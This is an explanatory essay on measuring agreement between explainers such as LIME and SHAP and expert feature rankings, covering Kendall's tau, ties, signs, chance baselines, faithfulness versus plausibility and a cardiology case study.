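In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn ("vomit" became "puked" and "lot" became "lots") and compared LIME's explanations before and after. Nine similarity measures gave values from 0.10 to 0.90 for the same two explanations. The 0.10 comes from a formula that the paper calls Kendall's, but it counts positions holding different words, which is much stricter than counting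 reversed pairs. Without that formula and its weighted version, the values still range from 0.50 to 0.90.

### Features on only one list

Tau requires both rankings to contain the same features, and two top-k lists usually don't. One solution is to calculate it only on the features they share. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplained*, do this to evaluate RealExp, their explainer for images and text. Experts mark and rank the parts of an image that matter, and the explainer supplies a list of the same length. The first score is the share of the experts' parts that the explainer found, and the second is tau on the parts in both lists.

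In the paper's worked example, the experts rank five image regions in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, and the explainer's top five are 3, 1, 7, 5, 2. Four of the five regions appear in both lists, so the first score is 0.8. Those four regions form six pairs, with four in the same order in both lists and two reversed, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. Region 9, which the explainer missed, and region 2, which it wrongly included, do not affect tau.

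Computing tau only on the features that both top-three lists share can hide serious errors. Suppose the experts rank five features A, B, C, D, E and the explainer ranks them E, A, B, C, D. The top-three lists share only A and B, which are in the same order, so tau is 1 even though the explainer ranks the experts' least important feature first. Over all five features, tau is 0.2.

With two shared features, tau can only be 1 or −1, and with one it is undefined. In Jiang and colleagues' text example, the experts and the explainer rank the two shared words in opposite orders, so the formula gives −1, although the paper prints 1.

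The rule also makes it hard to compare models. On one set of animal photographs, RealExp's explanations of a vision transformer (a network that relates all the patches of an image to one another) matched 92% of the experts' regions, with a tau of 0.58. For MobileNet, a small convolutional network, which combines local patterns in an image, the figures were 78% and 0.71. Jiang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks reason more like the experts, but the two taus cover different sets of regions. The transformer's explanations shared more regions with the experts' rankings, possibly including some that MobileNet's explanations missed and so could not be penalised for misordering.

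Fagin and colleagues keep the features that appear on only one list and infer their order. A feature on the explainer's list, for example, must rank above any feature left off it. If the experts list A, B, C and the explainer lists E, A, B, there are four features and six pairs. The experts' list implies that A, B and C all come before E, and the explainer's list implies the opposite, so three of the six pairs are reversed. A pair's order can't be inferred only when both features are on one list and neither is on the other. The analyst chooses a penalty between 0 and 1 for these pairs, with ½ as the neutral choice.

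### Ties

*SancScreen* (Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues) uses fractional ranks for features with tied ratings, giving each the average of the places they occupy. In its example, an expert rates four features +3, 0, 0 and −1. If the highest rating gets rank 4, the two zeros occupy ranks 2 and 3 and each gets 2.5, so the ranks are (4, 2.5, 2.5, 1). The footrule works on these ranks directly. The shortcut formula for rho above assumes there are no ties, so when there are ties, the analyst needs to compute rho as an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

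Kendall's distance needs a rule for pairs that are tied in one ranking but not in the other. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), a paper on ranking game-playing strategies, adds a penalty of 0.5 for each such pair and nothing for pairs tied in both. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) explains that a penalty of zero doesn't give a true distance. With a penalty of zero, an expert panel that rated every feature the same would agree perfectly with every explainer.

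When experts rank features in tiers, the penalty lowers an explainer's score even if it contradicts none of their judgments. Suppose the experts rate A and B high and C, D and E low, and an explainer returns ABCDE. Four pairs are tied in the experts' ranking but not in the explainer's, so the distance is 2 and tau is 0.6. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for ties and gives 0.77. A fairer approach is to score only the six pairs that the experts ordered, all of which the explainer puts in the same order.

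Ties can also affect RBO. Researchers have often broken them at random or by an arbitrary value such as a document's ID number. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) found that accounting for ties properly can change the scores substantially. Image explainers produce many ties. In the mammogram study, LIME gave each pixel one of only two values, and SHAP gave every pixel in a patch the same value, so part of the measured agreement may depend on how the software ordered tied pixels.

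### Signs

Explainers such as SHAP give positive and negative values, and so do some expert scales. Features can therefore be ranked by signed value, which reflects the direction of their influence, or by absolute size, which reflects only its strength. Jakobs and colleagues' experts judged payments that might break financial sanctions, giving positive ratings to features that favoured letting a payment through and negative ratings to features that favoured stopping it. The feature rated −1 in the example above comes last when ranked by signed value, because it is the strongest reason to stop the payment. When the features are ranked by absolute size, the ranks are (4, 1.5, 1.5, 3) and the same feature comes second, because it mattered more than the two rated 0.

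Ranking one set of scores by size and the other by signed value can create disagreement where there is none. Suppose the experts score the five features A to E as +5, −4, +3, −2 and +1. The order is ABCDE by size but ACEDB by signed value, and the tau between these is 0.2. An explainer that reproduced every expert score exactly would therefore appear to disagree badly with the experts if the analyst ranked its scores by signed value and theirs by size. Krishna and colleagues choose the top k features by size and check signs separately with a score called sign agreement, which counts a shared feature only if its direction also matches.

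Cosine distance uses signs and sizes together and needs no ranking. Jakobs and colleagues define it for two sets of values a and b as

cosine distance = ½ × (1 − Σ ab ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²))

Cosine distance is 0 if the values are proportional, and 1 if they are proportional with every sign reversed. If an explainer gives the five features +5, +4, +3, +2 and +1, its ranking by size matches the experts' perfectly, but the wrong signs on B and D give a cosine distance of 0.36. Multiplying all the explainer's values by ten doesn't change the distance, which helps because explainers use different scales. The largest values affect the distance most, so mistakes among minor features barely change it. Jakobs and colleagues also use a version of Hamming distance that ignores size and counts only mismatches in whether a value is positive, negative or practically zero.

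Of the five explainers applied to the random forest, one version of SHAP was furthest from the experts by median footrule distance but closest by median cosine distance. This may be because the experts rated many features 0. An explainer that gives those features tiny but different values ranks them in a definite order, which increases the footrule distance but barely changes the cosine distance.

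### What chance would produce

Interpreting an agreement score requires knowing how often a random ranking would score at least as well. Five features have 120 possible orders. One is identical to the experts' order and four are a single swap away, so a random ranking has a distance of at most 1 with probability 5/120, or about 0.04. Another nine orders are two swaps away, so the probability of a distance of at most 2 is 14/120, or about 0.12. A tau of 0.8 (one swap) is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but a tau of 0.6 (two swaps) is not. There is a 41% chance that a random ranking agrees with the experts at least as well as EABCD does.

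Three features can be ordered in only six ways, so an unrelated ranking has a 17% chance of matching the experts' exactly. If a study tries five unrelated rankings of five features, there is about a 19% chance that at least one matches the experts' ranking or differs from it only by a swap of two adjacent features.

Tau is also a coarse measure for short rankings. With five features, it can take only 11 values, 0.2 apart, so an explainer that scores 0.8 agrees with the experts on the order of just one more pair of features than an explainer that scores 0.6. With twenty features, the steps are about 0.01. Averaging tau over many separately explained cases also gives a finer measure, provided the experts rated each case.

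For top-k lists drawn from N features, each feature on the explainer's list has a k/N chance of being on the experts' list. There are k of them, so

expected number of shared features = k² ÷ N

Two random top tens drawn from 100 features share one feature on average, and two drawn from 20 features share five. With 100 features, the two lists share three or more by chance about 6% of the time. With 20, they share seven or more about 9% of the time. A 30% overlap between top tens drawn from 100 features can therefore be better evidence of agreement than a 70% overlap between top tens drawn from 20.

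The same formula helps interpret Krishna and colleagues' results on the COMPAS data, where they compared the top five of seven features. Two random top fives would share 25/7, or about 3.6, features on average, for a feature agreement of 0.71. The score couldn't fall below 0.6, because two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three. Rank agreement between random rankings would average 1/7, or 0.14. The explainers had higher feature agreement than rank agreement, but random rankings would too.

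With very long rankings, by contrast, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant. In the mammogram study, the average tau between LIME and SHAP over all the pixels was 0.15, which Rafferty and colleagues report as significant. Each image has more than 51,000 pixels, and pixels in the same patch aren't independent, so the test exaggerates the evidence. A tau of 0.15 means that, leaving ties aside, the two explainers put only slightly more than half of the pairs of pixels in the same order.

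### Why there is no pass mark

There is no generally accepted passing score. Jakobs and colleagues found no consensus on which measure to use, and Rafferty and colleagues note that medicine has no definition of sufficient explainability. The same threshold would also mean different things on different measures. Burger and colleagues tried to alter short texts until LIME's explanation was no more than 50% similar to the original explanation. They succeeded for 7% of the texts when they measured similarity with RBO (p = 0.9) and for 88% when they used Jaccard.

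Agreeing on a measure would not be enough either, because the chance level depends on the number of features and the highest achievable score depends on how much the experts agree. An explainer can't match every expert on a panel if they disagree with one another. The CLOUT physicians had an average correlation of only 0.71 with one another, so it would make little sense to require 0.9 of the network. Agreement between experts is a better benchmark than a round number, though it is a rough one when the panel is small.

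How much an error matters also depends on how the explanation is used. A doctor who reads only the first three features isn't affected by mistakes in the order of the features ranked 15 to 20, while an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature may care about that one feature wherever it ranks. Researchers can at least choose the measure, the value of k or p and the treatment of ties before they see the results, and report how random rankings would score.

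## What agreement with experts shows about an explainer

Researchers usually compute an agreement score to check whether an explainer describes a model correctly. The score is a valid test of this only if the experts' ranking also happens to describe the model.

### Four things called importance

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Because far more of its patients have cancer, the network may learn to look for the timestamp. Four different things could then count as the important features:

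- **What matters in the world:** the changes in tissue that cancer causes.
- **The expert ranking:** the signs radiologists look for, which may omit some that nobody has discovered.
- **Model reliance:** whatever the network's output depends on, perhaps the timestamp.
- **The explainer ranking:** the parts of the image the explainer scores highest.

A faithful explainer ranks features by how much the model relies on them, but the tester can only compare its ranking with the experts' ranking. If a network that reads lung scans relies on the timestamp in the image, an explainer that correctly highlights the timestamp will score badly with radiologists, while one that highlights the lungs will score well and hide the network's fault.

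Better experts wouldn't solve this, as an experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows. The experiment compared two versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in features that haven't yet been added. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features, so a feature the model never uses gets a value of zero. The observational version infers them from the known features, so an unused feature can get credit for being correlated with a used one.

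Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI was not an input, and the interventional version of the explainer gave it no importance, but the observational version gave it some. A doctor who expects BMI to matter would probably agree more with the observational version, even though the model could not have used BMI.

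A second experiment simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. It then fitted a model that tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional one. An expert with perfect knowledge of this simulated biology would therefore have preferred the observational explainer, which spreads credit to genes the model ignored.

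Loan data gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values and measured the change in the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. They conclude that the right version depends on the purpose, and that someone searching for genes may well want an explainer that is true to the data. But experts' knowledge also concerns the data, so their ranking can favour such an explainer even when the purpose is to check a model.

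An explainer can even work without direct access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that estimates feature importance from the data and a model's predictions, and cannot query the model on new inputs. It would be natural for such a method to match experts well, but the match would be little evidence of what the model relied on.

### How far the score can mislead

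For complete rankings without ties, the possible error has exact limits. Kendall's distance is a count of reversed pairs. A pair has only two possible orders, so if the explainer and the model disagree about it, the experts must disagree with exactly one of them. If the experts disagree with both, the explainer and the model agree. Counting over all pairs gives

explainer's error = (explainer to experts) + (experts to model) − 2 × (pairs on which the experts disagree with both)

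where each bracketed term before the last is a Kendall distance, and the explainer's error is its distance from the model. The tester knows only the distance from explainer to experts. The number of pairs in the last term can't be negative or larger than either distance, so the explainer's error lies between the difference and the sum of the two distances:

|(explainer to experts) − (experts to model)| ≤ explainer's error ≤ (explainer to experts) + (experts to model)

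The upper limit comes from the triangle inequality, which Fagin and colleagues include in their definition of a metric. It means that the distance between two rankings is at most the sum of their distances to a third.

Suppose the experts rank five features ABCDE, while the model relies on them in the order EABCD. The experts' least important feature is the model's most important, as the timestamp might be. The distance between experts and model is 4. Two explainers then give these results:

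| Explainer | Ranking | Tau with experts | Tau with model | Possible distance from model | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ABCED | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Two | EABCD | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 to 8 | 0 |

Explainer two's ranking matches the model's exactly, but a tester who judges explainers by their agreement with the experts would choose explainer one. Explainer one is also a lucky case, because the other three rankings one swap away from the experts' have a tau of 0 with the model's.

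The limits also show when a comparison between explainers is safe. If the experts and the model are at most r apart, each explainer's distance from the model can differ from its distance from the experts by at most r. So the explainer closer to the experts is certain to be closer to the model only if the two explainers' distances from the experts differ by more than 2r. In terms of tau, their scores against the experts must differ by more than twice the gap between 1 and the experts' tau with the model. If that tau is 0.8, which would be a good match, the scores must differ by more than 0.4. The explainer with the higher score may still be the better one when the difference is smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

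According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, the triangle inequality still holds for rankings with ties if the penalty for a pair tied in only one ranking is between 0.5 and 1. The inequality can fail for top-k lists. *An LSH Index for Computing Kendall's Tau over Top-k Lists* (2014) notes that none of the versions of Kendall's distance it discusses for such lists is a metric. Suppose the top two features, in order, are A and B for the explainer, A and C for the experts, and C and D for the model. Under Fagin and colleagues' rule with the neutral penalty of 0.5, the distance is 1 between the explainer and the experts, 2 between the experts and the model, and 5 between the explainer and the model, which is more than the sum of the other two. Fagin and colleagues prove a looser inequality, in which the sum is multiplied by a constant, so a study that compares only top tens has a weaker guarantee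 than one that compares full rankings.

### What the tester sees

There are four possible situations if one simplifies and treats both faithfulness and the match between experts and model as all or nothing:

| Explainer | Experts and model | What the tester sees | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Aligned | High agreement | Reliable, which is correct |
| Faithful | Not aligned | Low agreement | Unreliable, which is wrong |
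| Unfaithful | Aligned | Low agreement | Unreliable, which is correct |
| Unfaithful | Not aligned | Usually low agreement, but high if the explainer's errors resemble the experts' expectations | Unreliable, which is correct by luck, or reliable, which is wrong |

Low agreement is compatible with three of the four rows and high agreement with two, so the tester can't determine from the score alone which row applies.

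Researchers also use the same score to test models. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that work on graphs, compares explanations with human reasons to find out whether a trained model is right for the right reasons. When agreement is low, researchers testing a model this way will blame the model, while those testing an explainer will blame the explainer. *BAGEL* argues against calling the score accuracy, because an explanation can resemble human reasons without containing the model's own reasoning.

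Some evaluations combine an explanation's accuracy with its agreement with experts. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes a healthcare measure that covers both how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether clinicians would expect those features. If haemoglobin and ferritin rank highest for iron deficiency, the framework rates the model as more interpretable and more trustworthy. A model that used other features and reported them accurately would presumably score lower than one that used other features but reported ferritin.

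### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should use human judgement to evaluate faithfulness. They argue that people want explanations because they don't understand the model, so they can't tell whether an explanation describes it correctly. Anyone who did understand the model wouldn't need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to score against. People can judge only whether an explanation convinces them, so their judgements measure plausibility.

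This applies most directly to experts who rate finished explanations. Experts who rank features beforehand never see the explanation. For their labels, Jacovi and Goldberg use another premise, that an explainer should work for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Human labels reflect what the model should do. If the diabetes clinic's model misjudges a patient because it gives too much weight to age, a faithful explanation will put age first, and this will count as an error when the explanation is compared with an expert ranking.

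Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) point out in *QUACKIE* that if testers leave out a model's wrong predictions, they will evaluate explainers on different cases whenever they use different models. If testers keep the wrong predictions in, the same explainer will look better with a more accurate model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject helpfulness as a sign of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these explanations, because they would trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its predictions.

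The argument was about language models, but its premises don't depend on text. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies it to a clinical task with tabular data and biomarkers.

Two steps in the argument are open to challenge. First, people can judge explanations of models they do understand, such as the clinic's weighted sum, and an explainer that fails there deserves less trust elsewhere. Second, and more importantly, the argument shows that human labels measure plausibility, but not that plausibility carries no information about faithfulness. An outdoor thermometer doesn't measure the temperature of a room, but it is a fair guide to it if the house is unheated. Most defences of expert rankings claim, in effect, that models and experts are usually connected in this way.

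### Whether accurate models use the known features

One defence of comparing explanations with expert rankings is that a model which predicts well in a well-understood field has probably found the features experts already know. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls this the central assumption behind comparing explanations with known reasons in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. The catalogue also cites a recommendation to use only predictions that are correct and sufficiently confident.

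The assumption is sometimes safe. A very accurate diabetes model almost certainly uses blood glucose if that measurement is among its inputs, since doctors define diabetes by blood glucose. This supports ranking glucose near the top, but it doesn't support the experts' order for the other features.

Accuracy is generally weak evidence of how a model works. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset need not have learned the true rule behind the labels. Zhou and colleagues found an example in an earlier benchmark, where every photograph of a dog or a bird had a background that revealed the correct label. The benchmark's creators had assumed that an accurate model must be using the background, but a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

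Relying on the wrong feature can even raise a model's measured accuracy. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) had networks recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added misleading clues, such as a coloured square in the corner, that often matched the correct answer. As the clue became more reliable, the networks did better on test images with the same clue and worse on images where the clue was random. A hospital that tests a model only on its own records sees the improvement but not the decline.

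The assumption that a model uses the known features is much better supported if only those features could produce its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues change the data to ensure this. For example, they flip 30% of the labels at random, which limits the expected accuracy of any model using only the original features to 70%. They then add a watermark that depends on the new labels, so a model that clearly exceeds 70% must be using the watermark.

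Rychener and colleagues choose the task instead. Their models must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so the sentence with the answer ought to matter most. They checked this and found that removing that sentence lowered the model's confidence much more than removing everything else. In both designs, the researchers have reasons to believe that their answer key describes the model, whereas an ordinary expert ranking comes with no such check.

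### Whether agreement is at least evidence

A more modest defence is that agreement can be evidence of faithfulness without proving it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) calls strong overlap with human annotations "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected" (a rationale is the words someone marks as the reason for a label).

How good an indicator it is depends on two probabilities. A faithful explainer agrees with the experts when the model does. An unfaithful one agrees with them by chance or because its errors lean towards what they expect. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

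P(agreement if the explainer is faithful) ÷ P(agreement if it is unfaithful)

Suppose an explainer ranks five features, and its ranking counts as agreeing with the experts' if the two differ by at most one swap of adjacent features. A random ranking would agree about 4% of the time. If half of all models in the field are that close to the experts, a faithful explainer would agree half the time, about 12 times as often as a random one. Agreement would therefore raise even odds that the explainer is faithful rather than random to about 12 to 1. Disagreement would lower them only to about 1 to 2, because a faithful explainer would also disagree half the time.

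But unfaithful explainers are probably not random. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Transparent AI* that explanations of random forests and neural networks often look plausible but do not always reflect the model's decision process. If an unfaithful explainer also agrees with the experts half the time, perhaps because it follows correlations in the data, the ratio is 1 and agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. If it agrees with them more often than the models do, agreement counts against the explainer. The modest defence is therefore correct in principle, but its strength depends on how often models rely on the features experts name.

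Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured something close to this. They took six collections of texts in which people had marked the words or sentences that justified a label, such as the insulting words in a comment labelled as a personal attack. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language network, and then applied two deletion tests to the human rationales themselves. If p is the probability the model gives to its original prediction,

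sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p with the full text − p with only the rationale)

comprehensiveness = max(0, p with the full text − p without the rationale)

Both run from 0 to 1. If a model relied on exactly the words people marked, both would be high.

RoBERTa was the most accurate model, yet on five of the six datasets the human rationales had lower sufficiency for it than for logistic regression or a random forest. Their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, but still only between about 0.3 and 0.5. The more accurate model depended more on the words people marked, which is consistent with the first defence, but it also needed other words.

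The simpler models' high sufficiency doesn't necessarily mean that they reasoned like people. If a model's output barely changes no matter which words are deleted, every rationale will look sufficient and none will look comprehensive. In one comment that wasn't an attack, nobody had marked any words. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.97 because RoBERTa leaned towards "no attack" even with no text. Carton and colleagues propose rescaling both measures by the difference between the model's output on the full text and on an empty one. After this correction, rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than nothing.

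Individual failures had different causes. In a text about when an album came out, the annotator had mistakenly left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. For two sentences about a man on a couch, people had marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that settled how the sentences were related. The model's prediction collapsed when those words were removed (comprehensiveness 0.999), but also when only those words were kept (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues consider this rationale truly sufficient and attribute the low score to the model's failure to learn the expected rule.

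The annotators' rationales contained useful information about the world. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with only the rationale than with the full text, in some cases after retraining on rationales alone. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, accuracy rose even though sufficiency was only 0.85. So the annotators could be right about which words mattered even if the model trained on full texts relied partly on other words. An explainer that reproduced the annotators' choices would have misdescribed that model.

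These results come from text, and people marking words may differ from cardiologists ranking measurements. Another limitation is that deletion can leave texts unlike anything the model saw in training, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Still, Carton and colleagues tested the link between people and models, which researchers assume when they report only an agreement score.

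### Whether plausibility is worth having anyway

Some researchers defend plausibility for its own sake. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) cites the view that, of two equally correct explainers, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable because it is easier to understand. This seems right. A doctor with two minutes per patient can make more use of an explanation in familiar terms. But to know that two explainers are equally correct, someone must first measure correctness in another way. Agreement with experts can then help choose between them, but it can't replace that measurement.

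One expert ranking is an incomplete measure even of plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which is about language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that technical terms may convince a lay reader of an explanation whose flawed reasoning a doctor would spot. It also argues that comparing an explanation with a single human one ignores other valid explanations.

The more serious worry is that a plausible explanation may stop people from looking further. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people making sense of events need a good story more than an accurate one. In its example, a radiologist looks at a highlighted scan from a model that relies on spurious correlations. If the highlights look reasonable, the radiologist may not try to find out what they really show. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their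 Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because persuading people is a different goal from informing them.

According to the 2024 paper on text classifiers, its method trains the model to make decisions whose explanations look more like human ones, and never adjusts the explainer to suit people. If this worked, it would be an attractive answer to the whole problem, because bringing the model closer to the experts would also make their ranking a fairer test.

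Dembinsky and colleagues tested training of this kind on their clothing images, using the outline of each item as the human reason. One group of methods penalised the network when its explanation extended outside the outline or didn't match it. Averaged over the settings, these methods raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A method that instead trained the network on images showing only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Most of the improvement in the explanations came without a matching change in what the networks relied on.

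Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. In one setting with a very reliable coloured square, a combination of methods did make the network rely more on the clothing, and the explanations shifted towards the clothing too. But the explanations did worse on a deletion test, probably because they had shifted further than the network had. Explanations of the untreated networks could do very well on that test because they highlighted the square.

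## Cardiologists' criteria against twenty ranking methods

Cardiology should suit the expert-ranking test, because textbooks set out which parts of a heart trace point to which condition. In *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2024) compared 20 feature-ranking methods with these criteria, which they call the "gold standard".

### Three conditions and their textbook features

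An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave when the lower chambers recover. Within the QRS complex, R is the upward peak, Q is the dip before it and S is the dip after it. Cardiologists call a second upward peak R′. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each recording the heart's activity from a different direction. Leads I, aVL, V5 and V6 record it from the left, and V1 from the right.

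In first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block, the signal takes too long to pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones. Doctors diagnose it from a single feature, the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and should not exceed 200 milliseconds.

The other two conditions affect the right and left bundle branches, which carry the signal to the two lower chambers. If one branch fails, the signal reaches the chamber on that side late, by spreading through the muscle from the other side, so the QRS complex widens to more than 120 milliseconds. Right bundle branch block also produces an R′ peak in V1 and a notched S wave in leads I, aVL and V6. Left bundle branch block produces a deep Q wave in V1 and a notched or single-peaked QRS complex in the four left-sided leads.

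Mehari and colleagues took these criteria from *EKG-Kurs für Isabel*, a German textbook they chose for its simplicity and clarity, and turned them into lists of 1, 7 and 14 features. The lists are unranked, so every feature counts as equally important.

The dataset had 117 features, nine for each of the 12 leads and nine for the trace as a whole. They include the height of each wave but not whether the QRS complex has a notch, so a single criterion for left bundle branch block, about the shape of the QRS complex, had to be converted into 12 features, the heights of R, R′ and S in four leads. The other two features in the list of 14 are the duration of the QRS complex and the depth of Q in V1.

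### Twenty methods and a top-five score

The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public German collection of 21,799 ECGs. For each condition, Mehari and colleagues took patients with only that diagnosis and an equal number of healthy people, giving 1,592 recordings for AV block, 1,074 for right bundle branch block and 1,072 for left bundle branch block. They trained five kinds of model to tell the patients from the healthy people. On test recordings, the models were 94% to 98% accurate for AV block, 98% to 100% for right bundle branch block and 100% for left bundle branch block.

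Twelve of the 20 rankings came from applying SHAP, LIME and permutation importance to four of the models: a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression and a deep network. Three more came from the internals of individual models, such as the weights of the logistic regression. One of the three came from a Gaussian process, which has an adjustable length for each feature that shows how quickly the output changes with that feature.

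The last five methods rank features from the data alone, without a trained model. One uses a chi-squared test of whether a feature is related to the diagnosis. Another ranks each feature by the area under the curve (AUC) it reaches on its own. The researchers flipped AUCs below 0.5, so the scale runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

To score a ranking, Mehari and colleagues gave its first five places weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, added up the weights of the places held by textbook features, and divided by the maximum:

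score = 100 × (weights of places held by listed features) ÷ 15

If the features in first, second and fourth place are on the list, the score is 100 × (5 + 4 + 2) ÷ 15, or 73. A listed feature adds 33 points in first place and 7 in fifth.

In a random ranking, every place has the same chance of holding a listed feature, so

expected score = 100 × (number of listed features ÷ number of features)

With 117 features, this gives about 6 for the list of 7 and about 12 for the list of 14. A random ranking is also more likely to get a respectable score on a longer list. It would score 33 or more about 7% of the time for right bundle branch block and about 16% of the time for left bundle branch block.

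### Results for each condition

All 20 methods put the PR interval first for AV block. A random ranking would do so less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that none of the methods is completely broken, but it can't show that any of them is better than another.

A one-feature list also provides no way to judge the rest of a ranking, even though the models must have used other features. The software that measured the traces found a PR interval of 200 milliseconds or less in 236 of the 796 patients and a longer one in 23 of the 796 healthy people, so the textbook rule would have classified only 84% of the recordings correctly. The best possible threshold, 184 milliseconds, would have raised this to 88%, still well below the models' accuracy. Nine methods had QRS duration in their top five and eight had the height of the T wave in lead I, but the textbook list provides no basis for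 deciding whether these were errors.

The methods' scores differed much more for right bundle branch block. The table gives the average scores of eleven methods over five runs. The scores in the last column also count features that correlate with a textbook feature at 0.7 or more, positively or negatively.

| Method | Right block | Left block | Left block, with correlates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, own weights | 93 | 33 | 60 |
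| Chi-squared test (no model) | 87 | 33 | 100 |
| Random forest, LIME | 82 | 33 | 92 |
| Deep network, SHAP | 81 | 15 | 71 |
| Random forest, own measure | 79 | 31 | 97 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 72 | 33 | 94 |
| Gaussian process, own measure | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| Logistic regression, permutation | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, permutation | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Deep network, LIME | 28 | 2 | 66 |
| Deep network, permutation | 10 | 0 | 5 |
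| Random ranking (expected) | 6 | 12 | 36 |

Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For right bundle branch block, the random forest scored 82 with LIME and 72 with SHAP, but the LIME score had a standard deviation of 14, so the difference doesn't establish that LIME did better. The result also depends on what counts as a match. Seven methods had the S wave in lead V2 in their top five. It is not on the cardiologists' list, although the S wave in the neighbouring lead V1 is. The correlation between the two is 0.67, just below the threshold for a match.

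For left bundle branch block, 17 of the 20 methods scored 33 or less, and ten scored exactly 33. Most of these ten probably ranked QRS duration first and had no other textbook feature in the top five. Such a ranking seems reasonable, since QRS duration could separate the two groups almost perfectly by itself, with an AUC of 0.996. The score is low mostly because the other 13 features were absent, and the models may not have needed them.

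Counting features correlated with those on the list as correct raised six methods' scores above 90. Part of the rise is automatic, because the change adds 28 correct features, for a total of 42 out of 117, and triples the expected score of a random ranking to 36. But a random ranking would score above 90 less than 2% of the time, so these six methods were not picking features at random.

They may just have been picking features that differ between patients and healthy people. Mehari and colleagues almost certainly calculated the correlations over both groups together. Any two features that separate the groups well will then correlate, even if they are unrelated among the patients. Since QRS duration separates the groups almost perfectly, most other features that do so will correlate with it and be accepted.

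The only perfect score went to the chi-squared test, which also had the highest total over both bundle branch blocks when correlated features counted. A chi-squared test can't be faithful to a model because it doesn't use one. The score must therefore measure something other than faithfulness, probably how well a method finds features that distinguish the two groups. That is useful for choosing which features to collect, but a poor guide to which explainer describes a model correctly.

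The logistic regression, one of the five models, allowed a more direct check. The researchers had put all the features on the same scale, so its weights are a fair account of what it relied on. For left bundle branch block with correlated features, the weights scored 60, LIME 66 and SHAP 75, so the two explainers agreed with the cardiologists somewhat better than the model's own weights did. This doesn't prove that the explainers were wrong about the model, since SHAP also takes into account how much each feature varies, but their higher scores are not evidence of faithfulness either.

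### Two checks that conflict

As a second check, Mehari and colleagues identified the two features with the lowest AUC for each condition, called them "non-discriminating", and expected a good method to rank them near the bottom. For left bundle branch block, these were the height of R in lead I (AUC 0.5002) and the height of R′ in lead V6 (0.5009).

Both features are also on the textbook list of 14, so ranking them high raises a method's main score but makes it look worse on the second check.

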